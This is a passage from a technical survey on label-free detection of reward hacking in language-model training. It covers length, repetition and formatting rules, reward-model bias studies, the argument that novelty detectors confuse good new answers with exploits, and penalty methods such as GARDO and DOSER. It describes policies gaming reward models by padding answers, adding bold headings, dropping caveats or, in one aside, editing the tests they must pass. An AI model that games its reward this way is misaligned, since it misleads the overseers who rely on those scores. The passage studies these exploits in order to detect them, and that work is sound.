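Further training could still expose the padding. If the policy kept adding terms and length in the same proportion, the padded answer would cross the threshold once it was about 40% further from the average than it is now. This fits the sharp late rise in MOP that Miao and colleagues observed. The distance can flag a familiar exploit once the policy takes it to an extreme, but only after the policy has earned reward for milder versions.

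## Rules for length, repetition and formatting

Ensemble disagreement, per-token probability and Mahalanobis distance all fail to flag the padded answer about dense bread, because it resembles text that the reference model often writes. But a person can see at once that it is too long, repeats itself and has too many bold headings, and a few lines of code can measure length, repetition and formatting.

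Counting rules are the easiest label-free signals to run, since they need no second model and no access to the reward model's features. But somebody has to write each rule, usually after seeing the exploit it describes. The rule then checks new answers without labels, but it relies on knowledge from human readers, so an exploit that nobody has noticed has no rule.

### What the rules count

A length rule compares the number of tokens $L$ in an answer with the lengths of the reference model's answers to the same prompt. If those lengths have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the score is $(L-m)/s$. Another version, which makes no assumption about the distribution of lengths, draws 20 reference answers and flags a policy answer that is longer than all of them. If the policy still wrote like the reference model, its answer would be equally likely to have any of the 21 ranks by length, so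 the rule would flag 1 answer in 21, or 4.8%.

Repetition rules usually count $n$-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words:

$$\text{repeated share} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of distinct } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}.$$

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that makes small changes to the texts that a reward model scores. One change appends "and true is true" five times. Suppose a question asks for two ocean animals and the answer is "Dolphin and shark". With the filler, the answer has 23 words and therefore 21 trigrams (runs of three words).

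- Three trigrams contain the word "shark", and each occurs once.
- The other 18 cycle through "and true is", "true is true", "is true and" and "true and true".
- That makes 7 distinct trigrams out of 21, so the repeated share is 14/21, or 67%.

Ordinary parallel phrasing scores much lower. "If the dent fills at once, wait. If the dent fills slowly, bake. If the dent stays, the dough has risen too long" also has 23 words, but only 3 of its 21 trigrams (14%) are repeats.

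The compression ratio is an alternative that doesn't require choosing $n$. A program such as gzip replaces a repeated passage with a short pointer to its first occurrence, so repetitive text shrinks more. The ratio is unreliable for answers of a few dozen words, where the compressor's fixed overhead dominates. Both measures miss an idea repeated in different words. They also miss an answer that copies the prompt once, since nothing repeats within the answer. A rule must also count overlap with the prompt to catch the prompt-copying exploit that Bukharin and colleagues found for the Skywork reward model.

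Simple counts can measure formatting. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures format-related biases by counting characters, line breaks, exclamation marks and the double asterisks that mark bold text. A rule can also count headings, list items and emojis. A rule for stock phrases needs a list of phrases to match, such as "Great question" and "I hope this helps".

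### How much of the reward gain was length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much reward policies gain by writing more. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preferences: WebGPT (open-ended questions with human labels), Stack (technical questions with upvotes as labels) and RLCD (conversations in which a language model deliberately wrote one better and one worse answer).

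One method sorts answers from before and after training into groups by length, each spanning 20 tokens, and compares the average reward before and after within each group. Answers in a group have similar lengths, so length explains little of any gain within it. The average of these gains, weighted by the number of answers in each group, is the part of the total gain that length doesn't explain.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
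|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after training (tokens) | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of reward gain not explained by length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Correlation of reward with length, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| How often the labels prefer the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |

The 2.0% figure is the least certain because answer lengths before and after training barely overlapped on WebGPT, leaving few answers to compare. Tripling the KL coefficient kept the policy's answers shorter, and the share was 15.1%. On Stack, the SFT model's answers were already close to the length limit, so the policy could gain less by writing more.

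The last two rows show that the reward model exaggerates a mild tendency in the labels to favor length. On WebGPT, the longer answer is labeled better only slightly more often than chance, yet length accounts for about half of the variation in reward among answers to the same prompt. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models learned little from most training pairs and were confident mainly on pairs where length predicted the label. When the models were confidently wrong, they nearly always favored the longer answer.

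The researchers then removed the reward model altogether and paid the policy only for approaching a target length $L^*$:

$$R = 1 - \left|\frac{L}{L^*} - 1\right|.$$

Language models that simulated human judges preferred the length-trained policies' answers to the SFT model's 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Policies trained on the learned reward scored 58%, 58% and 63%. Length alone doesn't explain these gains, because picking the longest of eight SFT answers won only 48% of the time on WebGPT, even though those answers averaged 141 tokens against 118 for the length-trained policy. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty kept the policy from padding with repetitive text, so it had to become more descriptive to reach the target length.

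*ODIN* (2024), from NVIDIA and the University of Maryland, tried to take length out of the reward model. Its reward model has two outputs, a quality score $r^Q$ and a length score $r^L$, and learns to predict preferences from their sum. An extra loss term separates them:

$$\big|\rho(r^Q, L)\big| - \rho(r^L, L),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation within a training batch. The term reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score follows it perfectly. The policy then trains on the quality score alone. This nearly eliminated the correlation between reward and length, and at any given answer length the policies did better than those trained on an ordinary reward model. The weakness is that longer answers are sometimes better, and a quality score that must be uncorrelated with length has trouble rewarding them for it.

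### Lists, bold text and emojis

Formatting is another feature that a policy can change without improving its answers. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found strong preferences for lists, links, bold text and emojis in human evaluators, in GPT-4 and in top-ranked reward models. Biased examples making up less than 1% of the preference data were enough to bias a reward model significantly. Best-of-$n$ sampling and repeated preference training both exploited such biases, because changing the format of an answer is usually easier than improving its content. The jump in lists that Eisenstein and colleagues observed fits this explanation.

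Human evaluators share the bias, so formatting exploits are among the answers that the gold standard may also overrate.

### What current reward models reward

The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* still describes exploiting writing style, above all length, as the most common form of reward hacking. It also reports a strong length bias in process reward models, which score each step of a worked solution. Measurements on individual models are more mixed.

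*PIKA* (2025), a method for building training data with reward models, scored five candidate answers for each of 5,000 prompts. The longest candidate scored highest on 30.8% of prompts, compared with the 20% expected if length made no difference. Preferred answers were 7.5% longer than rejected ones, and the correlation between length and reward was 0.31, so length accounts for about 10% of the variation in reward.

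In some newer reward models, length bias has reversed. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the one that led the RewardBench 2 ranking, on school mathematics problems. Each problem came with a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct answer of about 171 words, and a wordier version of the correct answer, about 477 words long. A reward model without length bias would rank the short and the wordy correct answers above the wrong one equally often.

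All five reward models showed a significant length bias. An older model based on DeBERTa performed at chance when answers were of normal length but often favored the correct answer when it was wordy. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, more often ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one. A policy trained against such a model could raise its reward by leaving out necessary steps, and a rule that flags only long answers would miss this. A developer therefore needs to measure whether the model favors long or short answers before writing the rule.

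When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers, reward-model accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Training on these scores gives a policy an incentive to leave out honest expressions of doubt. A rule that counts stock phrases would catch this only if it also checked for missing ones.

*reWordBench* shows that reward models also react to features few people would think to measure. Wu and colleagues changed the inputs to ten leading reward models in 28 ways, each designed to preserve the meaning or at least the correct ranking. In the original mathematics test, every correct solution put its final answer in a box, and every wrong one put it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats could reduce accuracy from above 95% to 73%, because the models had relied on the format as well as the mathematics. Training a reward model to give similar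 scores to an answer and its paraphrase roughly halved its loss of accuracy on hard chat questions, from 16.6 to 8.7 percentage points.

Other exploits leave length and structure unchanged. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,203 pairs of a sound answer and a flawed one, 784 of them about law, policy and compliance. For those, attorneys wrote or revised the questions and sound answers, and a language model rewrote each sound answer to include one fault, such as an invented authority or a missing caveat. The flawed answers were on average 1% longer, so a length rule would do little better than chance.

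Eight open reward models scored the sound answer higher in 68% to 84% of pairs overall, but one model did so in only 21% of pairs where the fault was the removal of caveats. To test whether writing style explains the failures, the researchers estimated a style direction in each model's internal features by contrasting its longest and shortest sound answers. On the faults each model handled worst, removing this direction lowered the share of correct choices by 0.8 points on average. Removing the directions that separated flawed answers from sound ones raised the share by 16.7 points, but by only 5.3 if the style component stayed in. Style therefore contributes to these failures but does not explain them alone. Because the researchers wrote the faults on purpose, the benchmark shows that reward models can overrate flawed answers of normal length, but not how often training produces such answers.

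### Whether the feature explains the score

Length or structure alone is a poor reason to flag an answer, because people prefer longer or more structured answers when a question calls for them. On the three datasets used by Singhal and colleagues, a rule that marked the longer answer in each pair as worse would contradict the labels 56%, 60% and 63% of the time. Some of those labels probably overrate length, but the rule would still flag many good answers. Flagging an answer requires evidence that its high score depends on its length or structure.

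**Matching by length.** A developer can compare an answer's reward with the rewards of reference answers of similar length to the same prompt. If the reference model's 400-token answers typically score 1.8, a 400-token answer that scores 1.9 gets little of that score from its content. The comparison fails when the reference model never writes answers as long as the one being checked, as on WebGPT.

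**Regressing reward on length.** A line fitted to the reference answers estimates the expected reward at lengths where few reference answers exist. If reward and length are both measured in standard deviations from the reference average, an answer's expected reward is its length multiplied by the correlation between the two. Suppose an answer's length is 2 standard deviations above average and its reward is 1.9 above. With a correlation of 0.72, the line predicts 1.44 of the 1.9, or 76%. With a correlation of 0.31, it predicts 0.62, or 33%.

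A fit of score against length has to compare answers to the same prompt. Fein and colleagues note that corrections based on all prompts together may not work for choosing among answers to one prompt. Suppose answers of 20 and 30 tokens to an easy question score 1.0 and 1.5, and answers of 300 and 400 tokens to a hard one score 0.2 and 0.7. The longer answer scores higher on both prompts, but the correlation between length and score over all four answers is −0.74. The correlation of 0.31 in *PIKA* comes from all prompts together, so the bias within a prompt could be stronger or weaker.

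Fein and colleagues averaged a reward model's internal representations of wordy correct answers, subtracted the average for concise ones, and removed the resulting direction before computing the reward. This reduced the length bias without lowering accuracy on answers of normal length. A developer could score each answer with and without the direction and flag those whose scores drop the most when it is removed. For formatting, a developer could remove the bolding and headings and score the plain version. This formatting check can raise false alarms, because *reWordBench* showed that small edits can change a reward model's score for no good reason, and removing useful structure should lower it.

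**Length-controlled win rates.** AlpacaEval, an automatic evaluation, has a language model compare a model's answers with those of a baseline model. Developers could raise their win rate by making answers longer, which *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) set out to correct. As *RainbowPO* (2024) describes the method, a logistic regression predicts the judge's choice from the instruction, the model and the difference in length. In simplified form,

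$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma(q + c\,\Delta),$$

where $q$ is the model's advantage at equal length, $\Delta$ the difference in length and $c$ the judge's taste for longer answers. Suppose a model wins 62% of comparisons with answers 150 words longer than the baseline's, and each extra 100 words adds 0.4 to the sum in brackets. The 62% corresponds to a sum of 0.49, length contributes 0.6 of it, and the remaining −0.11 gives a win rate of 47% at equal length. The apparent lead came from length.

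Correcting AlpacaEval's win rates for length raised their rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers, from 0.93 to 0.98. This suggests that the automatic judge had overvalued length. Because a length-controlled win rate scores a whole model, it can show that a policy's progress is mostly length but not which answers are padded. The judge also has to be better than the reward model under test, or it will make the same mistakes.

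### Thresholds that depend on the prompt

Severe repetition rarely needs these extra tests. Few good answers repeat two-thirds of their trigrams, so a strict threshold should produce few false alarms. The rule also catches repeated text that the low-probability signal tends to rate as normal. Legitimate exceptions are mostly predictable, such as song refrains, tables, computer code and requests to repeat something. For code, held-out tests check the program itself, so surface rules matter less.

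Rules for length and lists need a separate threshold for each prompt. A fixed limit of 300 tokens would pass a 200-token reply to a question that needs one word, and it would flag nearly every adequate lesson plan. Comparing each answer with reference answers to the same prompt fixes both cases. If the user requests 500 words or a table, the limit should come from the request instead.

Even then, the rule treats the reference model's habits as correct. If that model tends to write answers that are too short, a better answer may be longer than any of them. The WebGPT policy trained only on length wrote answers 18% longer than the SFT model's and won 56% of comparisons. That is a reason to require both an unusual length and a score that length explains, and not to turn the rule directly into a length penalty. Such a penalty can move the policy toward a different bias. *Reward Bias Substitution*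 (2026) is named for this effect.

### The rules applied to the bread answers

Suppose the reference model's answers to the bread question average 112 tokens, with a standard deviation of 131 because a few are very long. These numbers match the length scores in the earlier two-feature example. The rules flag an answer with a length score above 1.96, a repeated trigram share above 30%, more than six bold headings or more than three stock phrases. The counts are invented, except for the finger-test answer's 14% repeated share, calculated above for its three lines about the dent.

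| Answer | Length score | Repeated trigrams | Bold headings | Stock phrases | Flag | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | −0.4 | 2% | 0 | 0 | no | +0.7 |
| Padded | 2.2 | 12% | 12 | 1 | yes | −0.6 |
| Finger-test | −0.5 | 14% | 0 | 0 | no | +1.8 |
| Scrambled | −0.4 | 4% | 0 | 2 | no | −3.0 |

The rules catch the exploit that the other flags missed, and they pass the finger-test answer, which several of those flags wrongly caught. The repetition rule doesn't help here because the padded answer repeats its causes in different words. The scrambled answer passes every rule. A check for missing punctuation would catch it, but a developer would write one only after seeing this exploit or reading about it.

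Length also explains most of the padded answer's reward. If reward and length have a correlation of 0.7 among the reference answers, length predicts 1.54 of its 1.9 points, or 81%. Subtracting the predicted part from all four rewards leaves 1.1 for the plain answer, 0.4 for the padded one, 2.0 for the finger-test answer and 2.6 for the scrambled one. The padded answer then ranks last, but the scrambled answer still ranks first.

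A carefully written 400-token guide with twelve headings and the same proxy reward would get the same counts and the same flag as the padded answer. If the user had asked for a full checklist of everything that can make bread dense, the reference answers would also be long and full of headings. The rules would then correctly pass the guide, but they would also pass the padded answer.

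## Why a new kind of good answer can look like an exploit

Ensemble disagreement, low per-token probability and distance in a reward model's features all flag the finger-test answer about dense bread, even though it is the best of the four. They all flag it because it is unlike the text that the models learned from. Making these signals better at detecting unfamiliar text would therefore not remove this false alarm.

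### The two-worlds argument

The reason fits into four steps.

1. A label-free detector computes its verdict from the policy's answer, the reference model, the old preference comparisons and the reward models trained on them.
2. Take a kind of answer that is missing from the comparisons. Two worlds are possible in which all those inputs are identical, but people rate this kind of answer above the reference model's answers in one world and below them in the other.
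3. The detector has the same inputs in both worlds, so it returns the same verdict.
4. "Exploit" is the right verdict in one world and the wrong one in the other, so the detector is wrong in one of them.

Suppose no labeler ever compared a three-line finger test with an ordinary explanation. Home bakers might love the test, or they might find it curt and want to know what went wrong. The existing labels concern other kinds of answers, so they would be the same in either case. Training on them would therefore produce the same reward models, with the same scores, disagreements and internal features.

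Guessing at random doesn't solve the detector's problem. If it flags such answers with probability $f$, it errs with probability $f$ in the world where they are improvements and $1-f$ in the world where they are exploits, and the two always add up to 1. The same is true across the whole class of answers, so a detector that catches 90% of them in the world where they are exploits must also flag 90% of them in the world where they are improvements.

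Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved a formal version of this problem for agents whose observed reward may be corrupted. In one world, the true reward in each state is $\dot R$, between 0 and 1, and a corruption function $C$ turns it into the observed reward $C(\dot R)$. In a mirror world, the true reward is $1-\dot R$, and the corruption function first flips the reward back and then applies $C$. The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds, but a policy that collects a true reward of $G$ over $t$ steps in the first world collects $t-G$ in the mirror world.

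Let $M$ and $m$ be the most and the least true reward that any policy can collect in the first world, and let $G$ be the true reward that this policy collects there. The policy falls short of the best possible result by $M-G$ in the first world and by $G-m$ in the mirror world. These shortfalls add up to $M-m$, so in one of the two worlds the policy falls short by at least half of the gap between the best and worst policies. The paper's example is a house robot that gets maximum reward in the shower because water short-circuits its sensor. The robot can also earn reward by baking cakes, and nothing it observes shows which of the two rewards is corrupt.

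The theorem allows any true reward and any corruption in every state, which is more pessimistic than a developer's situation warrants. Everitt and colleagues therefore call the result unsurprising, and go on to assume that some states are known to be safe and that only a limited number of the others are corrupt. Old preference comparisons work roughly like the safe states, since they tie the reward model to human judgment on familiar answers. The two bread worlds differ only on answers the comparisons don't cover.

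Step 2 is the premise most open to challenge. A language model's pretraining data may include thousands of baking forum posts. If bakers there praise the finger test, a world in which people dislike it would have produced different posts, so a detector built on that model has evidence that distinguishes the worlds. The argument therefore applies fully only to answers that no evidence, including the pretraining text, bears on. It also doesn't establish how probable each world is, which matters a great deal for what a developer should do.

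### Novelty and quality are different questions

A perfect novelty detector would pass the two familiar bread answers and flag the two novel ones.

| | Genuine improvement | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | Plain: passed, correct | Padded: passed, wrong |
| **Novel** | Finger-test: flagged, wrong | Scrambled: flagged, correct |

The detector sorts answers by whether they are new (the rows), but the developer needs to sort them by whether they are exploits (the columns). Even when the detector judges novelty correctly, two of its four verdicts are wrong, because it flags good new answers and passes familiar exploits.

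Real detectors don't measure novelty perfectly either. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, studied methods for spotting inputs from outside an image classifier's training distribution (out-of-distribution, or OOD, inputs). Feature-based methods measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training data, and uncertainty-based methods measure how unsure the classifier is about which known label to assign. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution. They trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks and showed it dogs. The dogs landed among the cats in feature space, because training had not required features that tell the two apart, and the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of only 0.537.

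Their other experiments are relevant to the Mahalanobis flag for reward models. Keeping only the feature directions that best separated the training images from a given set of outsiders raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one set of outsiders made detection worse on other sets, and finding them required examples of the outsiders. A developer who wanted the directions that separate exploits from reference answers would likewise need known exploits, and identifying those usually requires human labels. The experiments used image classifiers, though, and a reward model's features may overlap more or less than theirs.

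A theorem in *GradPCA* (2025) covers the other kind of error in the table. For any fixed detector, there is some out-distribution on which it does no better than guessing. Suppose half the inputs come from the reference distribution and half from the out-distribution. If the detector flags 1% of each, it is right on 99% of the reference inputs and 1% of the others, which makes 50% overall. This always happens when the out-distribution consists of inputs the detector rarely flags. The padded answer belongs to such a distribution.

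### When a detector can learn what is new

Detection that is impossible in general may still be possible under extra conditions, and learning theorists have tried to find them. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) ask when an algorithm that trains only on familiar data can approach the best possible detector as the data grow, whatever the unfamiliar data turn out to be. If familiar and unfamiliar inputs may overlap, no algorithm can do this in general. Even when the two don't overlap, detection with standard fully connected networks is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Texts of limited length meet that condition, but there are far too many of them for the guarantee to mean much. The results are more encouraging for images whose content and style both differ clearly from the familiar ones. Fang and colleagues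 conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, found more cases in which detection is learnable by relaxing the definition from uniform to non-uniform learnability. Detection is uniformly learnable if a fixed number of samples is enough for every distribution under consideration, and non-uniformly learnable if the algorithm always reaches the target accuracy eventually but the number of samples needed can depend on the distribution.

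| Assumption about familiar and unfamiliar data | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| They don't overlap | no | no |
| A gap wider than a fixed distance $\tau$ separates them | yes | yes, if the familiar region has a limited diameter |
| They don't overlap, and one has a smooth density | yes | yes, if the familiar region has a limited diameter |

A simple algorithm for the second row accepts an input only if no unfamiliar distribution allowed by the assumption could contain it. When the gap is wider than $\tau$, the algorithm accepts everything within $\tau$ of a known familiar example and flags the rest. If the familiar region has a limited diameter, a limited number of examples covers it.

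Even in the favorable rows, though, the guarantee is about whether an answer is new, not whether it is an exploit. The finger-test answer may be much farther than $\tau$ from every reference answer, and the algorithm would then correctly report it as new. To get a guarantee about exploits, a developer would have to count all good answers as familiar, including kinds that the reference model never writes. But the theory assumes that the learner's samples come from the whole familiar distribution, and samples from the reference model would never include those kinds.

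### Novelty as a reason to discount a score

The best reply to the two-worlds argument is that both worlds are possible but not equally likely. Reward models make larger errors on unfamiliar answers, so a high score on one is weaker evidence of quality, and a developer who ignored this would lose useful information.

The case that Gao and colleagues consider, in which proxy reward is gold reward plus independent normal noise, shows how much weaker once the noise can differ in size. Suppose that gold reward has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the error has a standard deviation $s$ of 1 on familiar answers and 3 on novel ones. Given a proxy score $p$, the gold reward is normally distributed with

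$$\text{mean} = \frac{p}{1+s^2}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{s^2}{1+s^2}.$$

For an answer with a proxy score of 3:

| | Familiar answer ($s=1$) | Novel answer ($s=3$) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gold reward | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Standard deviation of gold reward | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Probability of beating the average reference answer | 98% | 62% |
| Probability of a gold reward above 2 | 24% | 4% |

The novel answer is worth about as much as a familiar one with a score of 0.6, so a steep discount is right. The discount matters more because selecting for high scores also selects for novelty. Novel answers have larger errors, which produce more extreme scores, so if one answer in ten is novel, novel answers make up about 53% of those scoring above 3.

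But the expected gold reward stays positive for any positive score, however large the error, and the probability of beating the average never drops below 50%. Flagging every novel answer with a score of 3 would be wrong 62% of the time. In this model, novelty is a reason to shrink the score toward zero, but not to treat a high score as a sign of a bad answer.

That conclusion assumes that, before anyone looks at their scores, novel answers are as good on average as familiar ones. If their average gold reward is $\mu$ instead of 0, the mean becomes $\mu + (p-\mu)/(1+s^2)$. With $s=3$, $p=3$ and $\mu=-2$, which might describe text that drifts toward gibberish, the expected gold reward is −1.5 and the answer has a 6% chance of beating the average familiar answer. With $\mu=1$, which might suit a policy that has found a better way to answer, the expected reward is 1.2 and the chance is 90%. This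 is a milder form of the two-worlds argument, because $\mu$ depends on what people think of the new answers, and the old comparisons don't contain that information.

### Errors with heavy tails

Normally distributed errors rarely reach extreme values, so a very high score has to come partly from real quality. With heavy-tailed errors, a very high score may come from error alone. The table compares the normal error above with one from a Cauchy distribution of scale 1, a bell-shaped curve whose tails are so heavy that its variance is infinite. Gold reward again has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

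| Proxy score | Expected gold reward, normal error ($s=3$) | Expected gold reward, Cauchy error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.02 |

With the normal error, a higher score is always evidence of a better answer. With the Cauchy error, a score of 100 almost certainly comes from a huge error on an ordinary answer, so the developer should prefer the answer that scores 3. Kwa and colleagues prove general versions of both results for errors independent of gold reward.

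Even in the heavy-tailed column, the expected gold reward falls to the average but not below it. An extreme score is evidence of below-average quality only if the error is related to quality. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an Alignment Forum essay, says it deliberately assumed the two were independent because earlier work had already covered cases where pursuing one goal damages another. The scrambled answer is probably such a case, since the fragments that wrongly raise its score also make it unreadable. To turn a high score into a penalty, a developer needs to know that the particular oddity raising it also lowers quality, and novelty alone doesn't show that.

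### Looking for a penalty weight that works

A divergence penalty is the usual way to apply a discount during training. Its weight has to be high enough to make an exploit unattractive but low enough to leave a real improvement worthwhile. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) tested whether any weight does both.

They used four gridworlds, small games in which an agent moves around a board. In one, Rocks and Diamonds, the agent should push diamonds, but a switch makes each rock worth 10 points instead of −1. They trained three agents for each game. The safe agent learned in a version without the exploit and then stopped learning, the hacking agent learned from the observed reward, and the oracle agent learned from the true reward. Following Laidlaw and colleagues, they scored each agent by its observed reward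 $J$ minus a weight $\lambda$ times $D$, the divergence between the states it visited and those the safe agent visited.

A useful weight must rank the oracle above both other agents. The safe agent has zero divergence from itself, so beating it requires $J_O - \lambda D_O > J_S$. Beating the hacking agent requires $J_O - \lambda D_O > J_H - \lambda D_H$. If the hacking agent has moved further from the safe one than the oracle has, the two conditions together give

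$$\frac{J_H - J_O}{D_H - D_O} \;<\; \lambda \;<\; \frac{J_O - J_S}{D_O}.$$

Suppose the safe agent earns 10, the oracle earns 14 at a divergence of 2, and the hacking agent earns 30. If the hacking agent's divergence is 20, any penalty weight between 0.89 and 2 works. If its divergence is 4, no weight works, because the weight would have to be both above 8 and below 2. If its divergence is 1, the exploit is closer to the safe behavior than the improvement is. The penalty then lowers the oracle's score more than the hacking agent's, so no positive weight works unless the oracle already earns more observed reward.

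The researchers estimated the quantities from 1,000 episodes per agent, using two measures of divergence and two ways of choosing actions from an agent's value estimates. The soft choice gives every action some probability and favors those with higher estimated value. The greedy choice takes a random action 5% of the time and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. The table shows the share of ten random seeds for which at least one positive weight met both conditions.

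| Choice of actions | Divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Soft | KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Greedy | $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| Greedy | KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Across all the cells, a suitable weight existed in 42 of 160 cases, none of them in Rocks and Diamonds. The test favors the penalty by checking only whether such a weight exists. A developer would have to find it without seeing the true reward, and a weight that suits one seed may fail on another. But the test also compares only three fixed agents, which counts against the penalty, because training with it might produce a fourth that exploits less than the hacking agent and improves on the safe one. Gridworlds are also much simpler than language, and Laidlaw and colleagues' own penalty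 came close to matching training on the gold reward in their glucose simulator. The inequality still applies in any setting, so the improvement must earn more reward per unit of divergence than the exploit adds per additional unit.

Opryshko and colleagues propose a method that tests surprising rewards instead of penalizing distance. When the agent receives a reward far from what its current reward model predicts, the method simulates further training with and without that experience. It scores the two resulting policies with the current reward and value estimates, and keeps the experience only if including it doesn't lower the score. In Box Moving, pressing a certain cell gives 5 points, which gives the agent an incentive to push the box the wrong way. The method rejected experiences that led to this behavior. In a variant where collecting the 5 points didn't interfere with moving the box,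 it accepted all the experiences with this reward. A simpler rule that discarded every surprising reward also threw away useful experience and never reached the best performance, so a surprising reward was a good reason to check an experience but not enough reason to discard it.

For the closer look, the method uses experience known to contain no exploits and has access to where an action leads, which is how it tells the two variants of the game apart. The researchers acknowledge that it would fail if the reward model already valued the exploit, as with the boat-racing agent that circled to collect boosts instead of finishing the race. Such a failure in the gridworld would be equivalent to the case of the padded answer.

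### Sorting new outputs instead of penalizing all of them

Image generation has a similar trade-off between quality and discovery. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, fine-tuned a text-to-image model to earn a proxy reward such as the accuracy of text written in the picture. An ordinary KL penalty applies to every image. GARDO applies it only to images whose proxy reward looks suspiciously high next to the verdicts of two other reward models. For each image it computes

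$$U = w(\text{proxy}) - \tfrac12\big(w(\text{model 1}) + w(\text{model 2})\big),$$

where $w$ is the share of the other images in the batch that the image beats under a given score. An image that beats 95% of the batch on the proxy but only 30% and 20% on the other two models gets $U = 0.70$. One that beats 95%, 80% and 90% gets 0.10. The KL penalty falls on roughly the 10% of images with the highest $U$. GARDO also resets the reference model to the current policy from time to time, and it gives extra reward to good images that differ from the others in their group.

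The table shows results after training on GenEval, which checks whether a picture contains the objects and arrangements described in the prompt. HPSv3 is a separate model of human preference that neither the reward nor the gate used.

| Model | GenEval score (the proxy) | HPSv3 score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| No KL penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 |
| KL penalty on every image | 0.81 | 10.17 |
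| GARDO without the diversity reward | 0.95 | 8.61 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 |

GARDO reached the full proxy reward with much less damage to image quality than unpenalized training. The ordinary penalty preserved image quality even better but gained only about half as much proxy reward. That run used a weight of 0.01, against GARDO's 0.04, and skipped a step that rescales rewards by their spread. GARDO without the diversity reward still combines the gate with the resets, so the comparison doesn't show how much the gate contributed.

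A counting test comes closer to measuring lost improvements. The team trained models to draw one to nine objects and then asked for ten, which the original model got right 1% of the time. Training raised this to 28% without a penalty, but only to 9% with a KL weight of 0.04 on every image. GARDO reached 38%. The uniform penalty suppressed a clearly good new ability, much as a low-probability flag would reject rare but correct proofs.

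This is consistent with the two-worlds argument because the gate adds new evidence. Its two additional reward models were trained on other human judgments about images, so they can distinguish worlds that the proxy alone can't. They can also be wrong about a new style, and the main results don't include a false positive rate for the gate. The team shows penalized images that scored high on the proxy and very low on other measures, but this is weak evidence that the gate chose well, because it selects images partly for low scores on two of those measures.

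Offline reinforcement learning offers a different kind of additional evidence. There, an agent learns from a fixed log of past behavior and can't try anything out, so it tends to overestimate actions that the log doesn't cover. Many methods penalize all such actions. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalization*, sort them instead, with a method called DOSER:

1. Add noise to an action and let a model trained on the log reconstruct it. A large reconstruction error marks the action as unfamiliar.
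2. Use a second model, also trained on the log, to predict the situation that the unfamiliar action leads to.
3. Count the action as beneficial if that situation is itself familiar and is worth at least as much as the one that the best familiar action would lead to. Otherwise, count it as detrimental.
4. Push down the estimated value of detrimental actions and give beneficial ones a bonus.

An ablation on nine datasets of simulated robot movement compared three versions over four random seeds. A uniform penalty on all unfamiliar actions averaged 91.6 on a normalized score. Penalizing only the detrimental ones averaged 92.1 but did worse than the uniform penalty on three datasets. The full method, with the bonus, averaged 93.2 and beat the uniform penalty on all nine, mostly by small margins. Its largest gain, from 58.8 to 63.0, was on a log of mixed-quality running data, which contained plenty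 of poor behavior to improve on. Sorting the unfamiliar actions helped, but the uniform penalty alone achieved most of the performance.

DOSER can sort unfamiliar actions because each one leads to a new situation, whose value can often be estimated from the log. A single chat answer ends the episode, so there is no later situation to check. The closest equivalent is the user's next message, and predicting whether a baker will come back pleased with the finger test requires a model of what users like. DOSER also assumes the logged rewards are correct and guards only against errors in estimates beyond them. If an agent edited the tests it has to pass, the next situation would look familiar and valuable, so DOSER would give the exploit a bonus.

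## Measuring false alarms against gold preferences

The two-worlds argument shows that a flag can mistake a good new answer for an exploit, but not how often it does. Most work on label-free signals doesn't answer that question, and Miao and colleagues plotted only exploits that GPT-4 had matched to a list of known faults. A developer who wants to rely on a flag needs to know its false positive rate on the policy's own good answers. Measuring that rate requires gold judgments, but only for one test, not throughout training.

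### A test for a flag

1. Save copies of the policy at several points in training, including some from after gold reward has begun to fall.
2. Have each copy answer prompts that the reward model did not train on. Keep the answers whose proxy reward is well above the reference model's average for the same prompt.
3. Score the kept answers by the gold standard and sort them into genuine improvements, exploits and cases too close to call.
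4. Run the flag with a threshold chosen beforehand. For each copy of the policy, report the share of genuine improvements it marks, the share of exploits it catches, and the number of answers in each group.

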